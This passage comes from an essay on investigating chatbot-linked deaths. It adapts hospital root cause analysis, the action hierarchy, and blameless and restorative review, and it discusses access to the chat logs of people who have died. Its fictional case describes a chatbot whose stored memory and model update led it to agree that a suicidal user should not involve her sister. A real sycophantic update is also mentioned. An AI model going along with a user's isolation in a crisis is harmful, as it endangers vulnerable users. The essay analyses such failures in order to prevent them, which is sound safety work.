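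| 28 March | She says she has a plan. The chatbot gives a crisis number, then agrees that she shouldn't worry her sister. The conversation stays with the ordinary model. | Why did it agree, and why did the crisis model not take over? | Replays with and without the memory, and the routing record |
| 29 March | Software sends the conversation to a human reviewer, who closes the case after two minutes. | What could the reviewer see and do? | A copy of the reviewer's screen, that day's queue, the written instructions and the reviewer's own account |
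| 2 April | Ruth writes that she will phone her sister that night. The chatbot encourages her, and she doesn't write again. | Did she call, and did anyone else know? | Phone records and interviews with her sister, friends and doctor |

The reviewers replay the 28 March turn 200 times under each of four conditions. The percentages show how often the chatbot agrees to keep the sister out of it.

| | With the memory | Without the memory |
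|---|---|---|
| Model before the update | 6% | 4% |
| Model after the update | 31% | 9% |

Neither change alone explains much. The memory adds two percentage points on the older model and 22 on the newer one, so the reviewers should record the combination as a contributing factor. If they had tested the memory only on the older model, they might have concluded that it was harmless. OpenAI described a similar combination in its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

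The reviewer's account offers an explanation for the two-minute review logged on 29 March, which otherwise looks careless. She says that her screen displayed only the last ten messages, which included a crisis number, and that she had been instructed to close a case once the chatbot had given one. The developer can check both statements against its own records.

The interviews revealed events that were missing from the log. On 26 March, two days before Ruth described a plan, a clinic cancelled an appointment she had awaited for two months. She never mentioned the cancellation to the chatbot. Ruth also tried to get help on the evening of 2 April. Her sister recalls a missed call from her, and the phone records confirm it. Nobody knows whether Ruth would have called on 28 March if the chatbot had encouraged her to.

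### Who may read the logs after a death

Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son, Soelberg, never used ChatGPT. Her estate alleged in December 2025 that OpenAI had declined to provide the full history of his chats, Collins and colleagues report. The estate had an obvious reason to want them, but the account was his. A federal judge let Soelberg's estate continue its separate suit, reasoning that what caused her death and what caused his suicide were not necessarily the same question, The Answer San Diego reported. A reviewer would likewise need a different definition of an unsafe reply for each death.

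Privacy laws generally don't protect the dead, but this doesn't give relatives a right to a dead person's messages. Nolo, a publisher of legal guides, says that under a revised model law for US states, an executor can't obtain the content of private emails or chats unless the person who died explicitly consented. It is less clear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as such a communication. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI invoked the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

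Families who sue can get more information than those who only ask for it. The Tumbler Ridge judge rejected a blanket seal on 3 December and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of material about weapons. She noted that the province opposed secrecy and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. Courts can also order disclosure while the user is alive. A California judge told OpenAI to give the man's logs to Doe's lawyers within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

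PolitiFact reports that OpenAI filed Adam Raine's full transcripts under seal, so lawyers in the case can read them, but the public can't check either the family's quotations or the company's complaint that the quotations lack context. The National Law Review concludes that the court in the New York Times's case against OpenAI expected companies to remove identifying details and use protective orders instead of withholding logs altogether. A developer could follow the same approach in its own reviews without waiting for a lawsuit.

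Opening a log can hurt people who had no part in the decision. Ruth's conversations would contain details about her husband and children, and perhaps thoughts she wanted to keep from her sister. Living users also object to strangers reading their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI over outside companies' review of millions of conversations. A developer should therefore let only a small, named team open a dead user's log, record every time someone opens it, and remove details about other people before sharing it more widely.

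For research across many cases, the Center for Humane Technology suggests a system like the one US drug regulators use. In that system, hospitals and insurers keep their health data, and researchers receive only the answers to their queries. Such a system would protect privacy better than copying the logs, but the researchers would have to trust that the company had searched all its data.

Developers could also ask users in advance, through a setting that lets each adult name someone who may read their conversations after their death, or refuse everyone. Naming someone would supply the explicit consent that the model law requires. Many people would never open the setting, and some of those most at risk would refuse because they had turned to a chatbot for secrecy. The developer would still need a default rule for these users, and it should publish that rule before any family asks for access.

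## Finding causes and choosing changes that work

After reviewers establish what happened, they must decide which conditions made the harm more likely and which of those to change. Hospitals usually do both through root cause analysis (RCA), which has a mixed record.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens in a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The hospital analysed the incident and found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one of them brought in by an assistant, and that a double check had failed. It responded with a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens for another patient. All four measures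 depended on people taking more care, and none limited which lenses could be brought into the room, although the hospital had identified the second lens as a cause.

### Criticisms of root cause analysis, and the replies

Peerally and colleagues still call RCA promising, but they argue that hospitals borrowed it from industries such as aviation without the conditions that make it work there. The National Patient Safety Foundation had already tried to improve it with *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015). "RCA2" stands for "root cause analysis and action", and the panel behind it considered an analysis pointless unless someone carries out and measures the resulting changes.

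Both groups dislike the term "root cause" because it suggests that an event has only one. Hospitals usually list several. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) counted 504 causes in 214 reports from Hong Kong's public hospitals, or 2.4 per report, and the Joint Commission's reviewers found about eight contributing factors per suicide. The misleading term probably does less damage than the way teams connect the causes they find.

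Many teams use the "five whys", a technique in which investigators ask "why?" about each answer. The World Health Organization, England's NHS and the Joint Commission promote it, but *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) notes that the technique's popularity isn't based on evidence that it works. Peerally and colleagues add that it tends to present an incident as a simple chain of events.

In the fictional case of Ruth, a chain of "why" questions can miss a cause. The chatbot agreed that she shouldn't worry her sister because its memory held the instruction "Do not suggest therapy". The instruction was there because the system had turned a passing remark into a lasting rule. Both answers are true, but they leave out the model update of 21 March, and the replays showed that the memory did little harm without the update. The National Patient Safety Foundation suggests a diagram in which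 several causes can lead to one effect. A developer can also use replays to test whether two causes interact.

Hindsight bias is harder to correct. In Hong Kong, 30 percent of the listed causes were "violations" of policy by staff, a term that specialists reserve for deliberate breaches. Yet Kwok and colleagues found many reports in which someone had forgotten a step or been unaware of a problem. The investigators gave no evidence of intent and did not ask why the lapse had happened. Knowing the outcome may have made the lapses look worse, but poor training in RCA probably contributed too, since the hospitals' central authority had last run a course in 2009. The American reformers sensibly tell interviewers to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, but they offer no evidence that this removes the bias.

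Critics also doubt that local teams have enough skill or power. Hospital staff usually investigate their own hospital, whereas other high-risk industries use expert accident investigators. Peerally and colleagues suggest that local teams may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", leaving out anything the organisation thinks it can't change. Some causes are in fact outside a hospital's control, such as the design of a manufacturer's equipment.

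The reformers propose a team of four to six people that excludes anyone involved in the event. It should include someone who knows the method and someone unfamiliar with the process that failed. The team recommends the most effective actions it can think of, and the chief executive or another top manager approves or rejects each one, with a written reason for every rejection.

A chatbot's developer is better placed than a hospital to make changes that work, because it designs the product. However, its safety reviewers may have as little say over a launch as OpenAI's expert testers had over the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A developer also couldn't have stopped the clinic from cancelling Ruth's appointment.

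Follow-up is often poor. Peerally and colleagues report estimates that hospitals carry out 45 to 70 percent of recommended actions, and warn that a team working to a deadline can come to see the report as the end of the job. Like the Joint Commission, the National Patient Safety Foundation wants each action to have a responsible person, a date and a measure. In its fictional example, a patient's oxygen cylinder flies into the magnet of an MRI scanner, and the hospital decides to install metal detectors at the doors of its four magnet rooms. A safety officer must then carry five metal objects, including an oxygen cylinder, past each detector, and every object must set off the alarm. This is a much better check than an installation record. A developer could similarly test its safeguards by regularly sending invented crisis conversations through the live system.

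The last common criticism is that hospitals study each event separately. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 RCAs that a large American teaching hospital completed between 2001 and 2008. Surgeons left objects inside patients throughout the period, although the hospital analysed every case. After surgeons left a sponge in one patient, the RCA team concluded that the counting policy was "effective as written" and proposed to re-emphasise it at staff meetings.

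The analyses may have helped despite these repeated events. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and nobody knows how many objects its surgeons would have left behind without the reviews. But a team that had read all the cases together would have found it harder to call the policy effective. The reformers recommend pooled reviews of similar near misses every three or six months. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018) study 227 RCAs from the Australian state of Victoria and similarly suggest that hospitals might learn more by pooling what they already know than by repeatedly investigating similar incidents.

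*Forget Brexit* (2016), a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter column, agrees with most of the pitfalls that Peerally and colleagues list, but argues that RCA is still probably the most important learning tool for an organisation with a good safety culture.

There is little evidence on how well hospitals' own investigations work. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eleven studies of them, and none gave comprehensive figures on whether the same events happened again. In one study, local managers rated 84 percent of 277 completed actions as having made things better or much better, and none as having made things worse. Those ratings are weak evidence because the managers were judging changes in their own hospitals.

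### Why suicide is a harder case

A wrong lens has a short history, most of it inside one building. Suicide usually has a long one. Haylor, Sparkes and colleagues (2025), in *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, reviewed 16 papers on how community mental health services investigate such deaths. More than 80 percent of the papers identified RCA as the dominant method, and several objected to it:

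- Vrklevski and colleagues found that mental health investigators rarely identify a root cause, and judged RCA a poor fit for rare, complex events such as suicide.
- Fröding and colleagues described suicide as the "final outcome of several interacting factors over time" and argued that RCAs concentrate too narrowly on the patient's last contact with clinicians. They also found that some recommendations had little effect on suicide rates despite their cost.
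- Turner and colleagues warned that RCA findings can make services so averse to risk that they restrict patients more.

Other papers in the review were more favourable to RCA. Odejimi and colleagues accepted that it can't give conclusive evidence about a suicide, but thought it could "provide an indication of the underlying causes". The Hong Kong reports suggest how often investigators find nothing to recommend after a suicide. Only three of the 214 reports contained no recommendations, but all three concerned suicides, a fifth of the 15 in the sample.

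The concern about the last contact applies to chatbots. In Ruth's final conversation, on 2 April, the chatbot encouraged her to phone her sister. A reviewer who read only that conversation would find nothing to correct.

The other difficulty is prediction. Even explicit talk of suicide does not reliably predict who will die within the week. Haylor and colleagues point out that clinicians who know their patients also have only partial information, because people in the community miss appointments and spend most of their time unobserved. A recommendation to "identify high-risk users better" is therefore likely to disappoint.

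But some changes work even when no one can predict who is at risk. Removing a physical hazard from a hospital ward also protects patients nobody was worried about. The objection is therefore much weaker against reviews that look for hazards everyone faces than against fixes that depend on identifying the right person. Turner and colleagues' warning still applies to these reviews. For example, a developer could make its chatbot end every conversation that mentions death, which might protect the company from the next complaint but leave the user to cope alone.

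### The action hierarchy and how real recommendations score

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, developed the action hierarchy in 2001 by adapting a ranking that other industries had long used to protect workers. A change ranks higher the less it depends on people remembering to do the right thing.

| Strength | Typical changes | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
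| Strong | Redesign, simpler or standard processes, designs that make an error impossible, direct involvement of leaders | Tubes that fit only the correct device |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, more staff, fewer distractions, practice in simulations | Two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently |
| Weak | Training, warnings, new policies, double checks | A memo telling staff to check drips every two hours |

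The National Patient Safety Foundation accepts that weak actions such as training are often necessary, since staff have to learn how a new system works, but it objects to using them alone.

Three studies graded large numbers of recommendations against versions of this hierarchy.

| Study | Recommendations graded | Strong | Intermediate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues, Victoria, 2010–2015 | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
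| Kwok and colleagues, Hong Kong, 2016–2018 | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Lea and colleagues, review of studies from six countries or territories | 3,262 | 7% | 28% | 65% |

The rows aren't independent because Lea and colleagues included the other two studies. They found another 1,317 recommendations that didn't fit the hierarchy, half of them because they were too vague to classify. One hospital's reports contained the recommendation "provide counseling" 280 times.

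Some investigations propose only weak changes, which averages don't show. In Victoria, 72 percent of the RCAs contained no strong recommendation, and 31 of the 227 contained only weak ones. Those 31 would have failed the Joint Commission's requirement for at least one action of intermediate strength. In Hong Kong, training and education made up 61 percent of recommendations.

Kellogg and colleagues sorted recommendations by type instead of strength. Only 106 of the 302 root cause analyses (RCAs) they studied proposed any solution. The most common solutions were training (20 percent), changes to a process (19.6 percent) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2 percent). They give the total as 731 solutions in their summary but 499 in their results. The second figure fits their reported average of 4.7 per RCA.

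The grades depend partly on definitions. Lea and colleagues graded a new policy as weak but an improvement to an existing policy as intermediate. Such improvements made up 306 recommendations, a third of those they rated intermediate. If we count them as weak too, the weak share rises from 65 to 74 percent.

In *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* (2024), Dutch researchers Bos, van der Laan and colleagues try to grade recommendations more precisely. They first discard any recommendation that is unclear, doesn't describe the intended change or doesn't explain how it would reduce the risk or the harm. They place the rest in a "recommendation improvement matrix" according to whether the change acts before or after the event and whether it eliminates the hazard or only controls it. Withdrawing a drug to prevent an overdose would rank above telling a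 nurse to give the antidote.

The researchers applied the matrix to 115 Dutch reports on events around surgery. Only 161 of the 442 recommendations passed the initial filter. The top category included 44 percent of those 161, a much higher share than in Victoria or Hong Kong, but only 16 percent of all 442. When seven experts independently graded 16 recommendations, their agreement was only "fair", with a coefficient of 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

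*Improved quality of recommendations after sentinel event analysis* (de Feiter, Visser and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether training in the matrix produces better recommendations. At a patient safety conference in Saudi Arabia, 36 professionals worked in small groups to write recommendations for a case in which a patient had not properly resumed treatment with a blood thinner. They then took a three-hour workshop and revised their recommendations. The share that passed the filter rose from 61 to 83 percent.

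The improvement came from discarding recommendations. Before the training, 22 of 36 passed, and afterwards 19 of 23 did, so the groups ended up with fewer acceptable recommendations. No group added a new one, and three of the eight groups left before the revision. The researchers report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005), but an ordinary chi-squared test on those counts gives about 0.08, so chance is a plausible explanation. Participants answered an average of one in eight test questions fully correctly, yet those who gave feedback rated the method's usability at 4.43 out of 5. The filter may still be useful for removing vague proposals, but people have to come up with better ones themselves.

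The hierarchy also needs evidence. Its logic is persuasive for wrong lenses and misconnected tubes, because a physical shape can prevent these errors without relying on anyone's memory. But Lea and colleagues found that hospitals use such rankings with little empirical support. A weak grade is a prediction that a change won't last, not evidence that patients were later harmed.

### Evidence that reviews can save lives

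The best evidence in favour of learning from suicides comes from reviews of many deaths together.

*Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* recounts how the Department of Veterans Affairs pooled its hospitals' root cause analyses of suicides and attempts between December 1999 and June 2006. The department used this analysis to build a checklist that helps staff find and remove physical hazards on psychiatric wards. Bradley Watts and colleagues reported in 2012 that suicides on the department's mental health wards had fallen from about 2.6 to 0.9 per 100,000 admissions after the checklist came into use.

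Patients can help with this kind of search. The same review describes an older study in which two researchers asked patients about weaknesses in their ward's safety. Most had already thought about it, and they identified many problems that the professionals had missed. A developer could pay people who have come through a crisis to examine its safeguards, with a clinician's support.

In England, a national inquiry studies suicides among people who had recent contact with mental health services. It asks the clinicians responsible for each patient to complete a questionnaire, then makes recommendations to all services, which have included removing hazards from wards and contacting patients within seven days of discharge. *Learning from clinicians' views of good quality practice in mental healthcare services* (Littlewood, Quinlivan and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers have linked such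 measures to later falls in patient suicide.

David While and colleagues published the main study of this link in the *Lancet* in 2012. They compared suicide rates in English and Welsh services before and after each service adopted a recommendation, and compared services that had adopted many with those that had adopted few. Round-the-clock crisis care was associated with the largest fall, from about 11.4 to 9.3 suicides per 10,000 patient contacts a year. In services that began reviewing each suicide with staff from several professions, the rate fell from about 11.6 to 10.5. The rate fell little in services that did not adopt the recommendations.

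These results don't fit the action hierarchy well. The hierarchy ranks staffing measures, such as crisis care, as intermediate, and Kwok and colleagues would probably have graded a proposal for further review as weak. A weak grade therefore shouldn't rule out a change that direct evidence supports.

But before-and-after studies have serious limits. Suppose a group of hospitals averages three suicides a year and introduces a checklist after a year with six. If the next year has three, the checklist will seem to have halved suicides even if it did nothing. Other reforms may also begin at the same time, and shorter hospital stays can move deaths from the ward to the weeks after discharge.

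*Suicide in Psychiatric Inpatients* reports that the rate in the Austrian region of Tyrol also fell by about two thirds, from 132 to 45.7 suicides per 100,000 admissions in about 20 years. Suicide in the general population fell by only a quarter. The researchers think prevention in hospitals may explain the difference, but they can't say which measures helped. The American fall came faster and followed a specific change, so the checklist is a more likely explanation there, but the American rate is so low that it is based on very few deaths.

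Comparing services, as While and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence than tracking one national rate because it partly controls for changes that affected every service. But the services that adopted recommendations may also have had better managers or more money. Littlewood and colleagues add that nobody has systematically checked how far services follow the inquiry's recommendations in everyday practice. Gains can also level off. Suicide rates on UK wards have not fallen since 2016, according to *Umbrella review of psychosocial and ward-based interventions*, even though prevention there has kept focusing on the physical environment.

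The studies make it plausible that pooled review followed by specific changes prevents some suicides, but they don't show that an individual RCA does. A developer should therefore use a single case to look for others like it. After finding the instruction in Ruth's memory, the reviewers could have software count how many other accounts contain an instruction that discourages help, without anyone reading the conversations. They could then compare a sample of replies to those users from before and after the March update. If the same fault appears in thousands of accounts, the developer should remove the hazard even if it can't prove the fault's role in Ruth's case.

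Developers can also put changes into effect more easily than hospitals can, because they can build much of what they decide into the software, whereas a hospital has to persuade each clinician. *Reducing suicides in mental healthcare* cites a German survey in which only 13.2 percent of clinicians said they would offer follow-up contact after a patient left hospital, although guidelines recommend it.

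### Eight possible changes after Ruth's death

Ruth's reviewers might consider the following changes. The grades are adapted from the hospital hierarchy. These grades are judgments, since no study has tested whether that hierarchy predicts which changes work in a chatbot.

| Change | Grade | Side effect to watch for | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remind human reviewers of the policy on suicidal users | Weak | Slower reviews, so urgent cases wait longer | Put test cases in the queue a month later and count correct decisions |
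| 2. Train reviewers using past cases | Weak | Reviewers refer too many people, to be safe | Repeat the test after six months, including with new staff |
| 3. Warn users that the chatbot is not a crisis service | Weak | Users ignore the warning or stop confiding | Show it to a random half of users and compare how many open crisis resources |
| 4. Instruct the model to encourage contact with people who could help | Weak to intermediate | It may send someone to a relative who abuses them | Replay long conversations with and without the instruction |
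| 5. Show reviewers the relevant history, and stop them closing a case just because the chatbot gave a crisis number | Intermediate | Staff see more private material | Give reviewers the same old cases on either the old or the new screen, chosen at random |
| 6. Lower the threshold for showing crisis resources from 0.70 to 0.65 | Intermediate | More false alarms, which may teach users to hide distress | Have clinicians judge a random sample of messages that score between the two |
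| 7. Block any model update that fails a set of replay tests | Strong | Staff may tune the model to the tests, and urgent fixes may wait | Use hidden conversations, replace them often and check real ones after launch |
| 8. By default, stop memory from storing or applying instructions that discourage help | Strong | Users with good reasons to avoid therapy may feel pestered | Replay old conversations, then release the change to a random share of users first |

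The reminder would not have helped Ruth. The human reviewer was following her instructions when she closed Ruth's case after two minutes, so reminding her of the policy would only have reinforced the mistake. Training would also reinforce it unless the developer first changes the instructions and the screen.

An instruction to the model is hard to place in the hierarchy, which was designed for people. It resembles a memo, but a person may not read a memo, whereas the model receives the instruction every time. The warnings that Wang and colleagues gave to AI agents reduced harm but didn't eliminate it. Relying on instructions can also be dangerous. In Ruth's case, one cause of the harm was an instruction that the model followed too readily.

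The developer can measure the trade-off in setting the threshold. Suppose 100,000 messages a day score between 0.65 and 0.70, and clinicians judge that 2 percent of them come from someone in danger. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 would add crisis resources to 2,000 messages a day that call for them and 98,000 that don't. That may be worthwhile if the resources appear as a small link, but much less so if they interrupt the conversation, because people who find this irritating may stop mentioning how they feel.

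The replays already give an estimate of the memory change's effect. Removing the memory reduced the share of unsafe replies from 31 to 9 percent, while going back to the older model reduced it to 6 percent. With 200 replays of each version, this difference could easily be chance, so the results don't show which single change works better. But the memory change would also protect users after later updates, while going back to an old model is only a temporary fix.

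The remaining 9 percent is a reason to test updates as well. The release test (change 7) would have to include stored memories and conversations lasting several weeks, because a test with short conversations and an empty memory would have missed the fault. The reviewers also need to find out why the crisis model didn't take over on 28 March before they can propose a remedy for that.

A "strong" change in this ranking is reliable, but not necessarily beneficial. Peerally and colleagues warn that attempts to reduce one risk can create others, and a change to a chatbot's default response reaches every user. Some people avoid therapy because a therapist harmed them, and some need to keep relatives at a distance. A chatbot that repeatedly recommended therapy and contact with family could drive these users away. The new default should therefore let the chatbot respect a user's refusal of either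 in an ordinary conversation, but not treat that refusal as a reason to support isolation once the user describes a plan for suicide.

If the reviewers could make only three changes at first, the best choices would be the memory default, the release test, and the new screen and closing rule for human reviewers, because they have direct evidence of the cause each one addresses. They could decide on the threshold after clinicians had judged the sample of messages.

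### When "no one intervened" counts as a cause

The Joint Commission and the National Patient Safety Foundation both recommend counting a failure to act as a cause only if someone already had a duty to act. Adam Raine's parents allege that no one at OpenAI stepped in before his death. A reviewer following this rule could list "no one intervened" as the cause of such a case only if that duty existed, and it isn't settled whether a chatbot's developer has one.

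In its own example, the Foundation rejects the statement that a nurse "did not check for STAT orders every half hour" (STAT means urgent), because nobody had given her that task. It accepts the statement that the hospital had not assigned particular nurses to check orders at set times, which made delays more likely. This is still an omission, but it is the organisation's, and a manager can correct it. The example assumes that a hospital has a duty to organise its work safely, but whether an AI developer has a similar duty is disputed.

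The claim that "no one intervened" also raises two questions. One is factual, whether an intervention would have lowered the risk, and the other is whether someone owed the user that intervention. A court needs to answer both before it holds a company liable, but a reviewer who wants to protect the next user can recommend a safeguard based on the factual answer alone.

In Ruth's case, the phrase covers three different failures.

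- The human reviewer closed the case. She had a duty to assess it and did so as instructed, so the contributing factors are the closing rule and a screen that showed only ten messages.
- The crisis model didn't take over after Ruth described a plan. If the developer's rules required the switch, this was a breach of an existing duty and belongs among the causes, along with whatever explains it.
- Nobody contacted her sister. The developer had never undertaken to contact relatives, and Ruth had not named anyone for it to call. The reviewers should record this as a missing safeguard and not as a cause.

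Contacting the sister might or might not have helped. Ruth tried to phone her on 2 April, which suggests that Ruth might have welcomed earlier contact. But on 28 March Ruth had wanted to keep her out of it, and a call from the company to her sister might have felt like a betrayal. Letting users choose a trusted contact in advance would avoid some of this problem, but only for those who choose one.

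Recording a missing safeguard separately could make it easy to ignore. The Foundation's rules for leaders help prevent this by requiring a written reason for rejecting a recommended action and allowing only an organisation's top leaders to accept a risk on its behalf. A developer could apply the same rules to every safeguard that its reviewers find missing. If its leaders adopt a trusted-contact system, a later failure to notify the contact would count as a cause. If they reject it and another user dies in similar circumstances, the next reviewers can examine when and why the leaders made that decision.

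## What blameless review would need

The reviewers learned why a colleague had closed Ruth's case after two minutes because the colleague told them about her instructions and her ten-message screen. If she had feared dismissal or a lawsuit, she might have said only that she had followed policy. Software companies, hospitals and airlines have tried to make this kind of honesty safe, partly by promising staff fair treatment and partly through laws that limit what courts can see. A chatbot developer can promise fair treatment today but has little of that legal protection.

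### Three ways to treat the people involved

A blameless review looks for conditions to change rather than people to punish. Software engineers use it after outages and call the written report a postmortem. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, the writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted correctly on the information they had. Teams decide in advance which events need a postmortem, such as any loss of data. Senior engineers check the draft, and the team shares it widely within the company, leaving out anything that could identify a user. In Google's example, an engineer's release took down a critical service for four minutes. He reversed it at once, and colleagues gave him two small bonuses and a round of applause at a company-wide meeting. Google credits postmortems with reducing outages but gives no figures.

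Just culture is a set of workplace rules that protect people who make or report honest mistakes but still hold people answerable for reckless conduct. England's NHS publishes *A Just Culture Guide* for managers. Foster, in *Using restorative practice in health care*, presents it as a way to treat staff fairly and systematically. One of the guide's tests is whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture*, object that the guide focuses on individual failings and so is still closer to punishment than to repair.

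In a restorative review, the reviewers ask who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. The *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (2024) counts the patient or customer, the staff involved, the organisation and the surrounding community among those who may be hurt. In a punitive inquiry, investigators instead ask which rule was broken, who broke it and what that person deserves, according to *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's book on the subject.

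Suppose software flags a man's messages to a chatbot about wanting to hurt his neighbour. Marek, a reviewer at the chatbot's developer, reads them, closes the account and tells no one, although under the rules he should pass any threat against a particular person to a senior colleague. Three weeks later the man seriously injures the neighbour.

In a blameless review, Marek explains that closing an account takes one click but a referral takes 20 minutes, and his managers expect him to finish 30 cases an hour. The report, which calls him "the reviewer" instead of using his name, recommends that the software send a case to a senior colleague whenever someone closes an account because of a threat.

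Under just culture, a manager asks whether Marek made an honest mistake, took a shortcut his colleagues also take, or acted recklessly. To find out, she could slip the same case into ten colleagues' queues. If seven also close it without a referral, disciplining Marek would be unfair and leave the problem in place. If all ten refer it and Marek has ignored two earlier warnings, she might move him to other work.

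In a restorative review, a facilitator invites the neighbour, the man's family, Marek and the manager who set the target. The neighbour may want to know what the company had read about her and who will pay for her treatment. Marek may need counselling. The manager may owe the neighbour an explanation and Marek's team a different target. Nobody has to attend, and *Restorative initiatives* (Wailling, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) stresses that people can take part without meeting face to face.

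The blameless review would probably produce the best repair to the software, but the neighbour would hear nothing from it. Just culture deals with the rare reckless employee, but its questions tend to go only to Marek unless someone also puts them to whoever set the target. The restorative review includes everyone and is the hardest to arrange, especially if the neighbour is suing. A developer could combine the methods by first deciding whether anyone had acted recklessly, then telling everyone else they won't be disciplined, and involving the injured person in the learning that follows.

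### What fear of blame does to an investigation

*Suicide Investigations in Adult Community Mental Health Services* (Haylor, Sparkes and colleagues, 2025) draws on accounts from 19 people in England with recent experience of such investigations. Six managers gave individual interviews, while four clinicians, six carers and three investigators took part in separate focus groups. Each group gave an account that protected its own position.

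- Clinicians. None of the four named anything they could have done differently. One described a young man who "ticked a lot of boxes" for suicide risk but had declined every option and was capable of making that decision.
- Carers. They were certain that services could have prevented the death by listening to them. They did not discuss whether their own relationship with the person helped to explain it.
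- Managers. They attributed poor learning to the investigators' methods. They knew that clinicians were afraid to speak, but none described a plan for dealing with that.
- Investigators. None had ever found a root cause. They checked whether staff had followed policy, but did not ask whether the policy's way of assessing risk was any good.

One investigator had never felt that clinicians were holding anything back, while a manager said that people who expect blame "won't say anything". Investigators can't easily tell when someone is withholding information. But the investigators and managers worked for different organisations, so both people may have described their own workplace accurately.

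A deeper problem with the study is that the carers and investigators did not report a fear of blame. Haylor and colleagues infer it, partly from what the interviewees left out. But a clinician who says she did nothing wrong may be right, and a carer who says that nobody listened may be reporting what happened. Nineteen interviews also can't show how many lessons the services missed. The study does suggest that reassuring frontline staff is not enough, because the people who commission and conduct the review also have positions to defend. At a chatbot developer, they might include the person who chose the classifier's threshold.

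One manager suggested that if it was already clear in the first week that nobody had acted wilfully, staff should be told so then. This would take a developer almost no effort, and staff would hear it before the interviews, when it could still affect what they say.

Being investigated can also harm staff. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (Beezhold, Porter and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by the UK's medical regulator of 114 doctors who died while under its investigation between 2005 and 2013, 28 of them by suicide or suspected suicide. The paper contrasts this share, about a quarter, with suicide's 1 percent share of all deaths. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most people who die are old, and suicide causes a much larger share of deaths at working age. Illness may also have led to both the investigation and the death. Even so, 28 deaths are reason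 enough to offer support to anyone under review.

The usual argument for blameless review is that people who feel safe report more, and that more reporting prevents harm. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 quantitative studies published since 2021. Supportive and non-punitive responses generally went with less distress among staff. But 40 of the studies measured distress or recovery, only one measured disclosure, and none followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents. Most were surveys at a single point in time, so distress may also have made people judge their employers more harshly. It is plausible that people who feel safe report more, but this is largely untested, and the claim that more reporting prevents harm is even less tested.

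### Two services that changed their reviews

The public mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast introduced a restorative process in November 2018. Before then, teams from outside the unit that treated the patient carried out its root cause analyses. The new reviews include the treating clinicians, and staff ask the family for its questions and recommendations. *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences* (Turner, Sveticic and colleagues, 2022) compared staff surveys and recommendations from before and after the change.

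| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff afraid of disciplinary action after an incident | 35% | 27% |
| Staff who trusted the hospital to handle incidents fairly | 25% | 40% |
| Recommendations that auditors graded as weak | 73% | 61% |
| Recommendations with a plan to test whether they worked | 7% | 23% |

Staff felt safer, although fewer than half trusted the hospital even after the change. The improvement in recommendations is harder to interpret because the service was reviewing a different mix of events. Suicides made up 34 of the 39 earlier cases but 8 of the 19 later ones, which included more suicide attempts. Reviewers may find it easier to write a good recommendation when the patient has survived and can explain what happened. Many of the evaluators worked for the service.

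Families got less from the reviews than the method is meant to give them. The service recorded asking patients or carers for their views in 11 of the 19 reviews, and everyone it asked agreed to take part. It gave formal feedback in only eight. Turner and colleagues did not survey families about the process or measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

*Reorienting the Way a Community Mental Health Service Responds to Suicide* (Abdalla, Whitehead and colleagues, 2026) describes a "learning circle" that a youth mental health service in Melbourne has used for about ten years. One member of a small panel talks with the treating team about the case while the rest of the panel listens. Then, in front of the team, the panel discusses what it heard. The team responds, and everyone considers what to change. The panel includes senior clinicians and a staff member with lived experience.

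Abdalla and colleagues interviewed 11 staff members for an average of 24 minutes each. Nine called the process supportive, and seven said it encouraged less defensive care. The researchers didn't measure outcomes, so we can't tell from this study whether the process prevented harm. Nine interviewees raised the question of including families, who often had no part in the process and did not always receive the report.

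One clinician found it powerful to hear that the team "had done a really good job". That may well have been true, but a panel that relies mainly on the treating team's account could also reassure people who had missed something. Abdalla and colleagues suggest running the circle alongside a mandatory investigation, which would provide a check on that account. A chatbot developer could check its staff's accounts against the conversation log.

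Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe a firmer promise at a European airline, which lets crews watch a reconstruction of an unusual flight, built from the aircraft's data. The airline, its safety department and the pilots' union agreed in advance that no other safety or disciplinary investigation would follow. A developer could make the same promise to engineers who help to replay a harmful conversation, but it could promise only that the company itself would not punish them. A death linked to a chatbot is also likely to attract attention from the press and the courts. In a small set of cases that they mostly knew at first hand, Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues found that such attention made leaders less willing to respond restoratively.

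### The legal shelter in hospitals and aviation

| Scheme | What it protects | What it leaves open |
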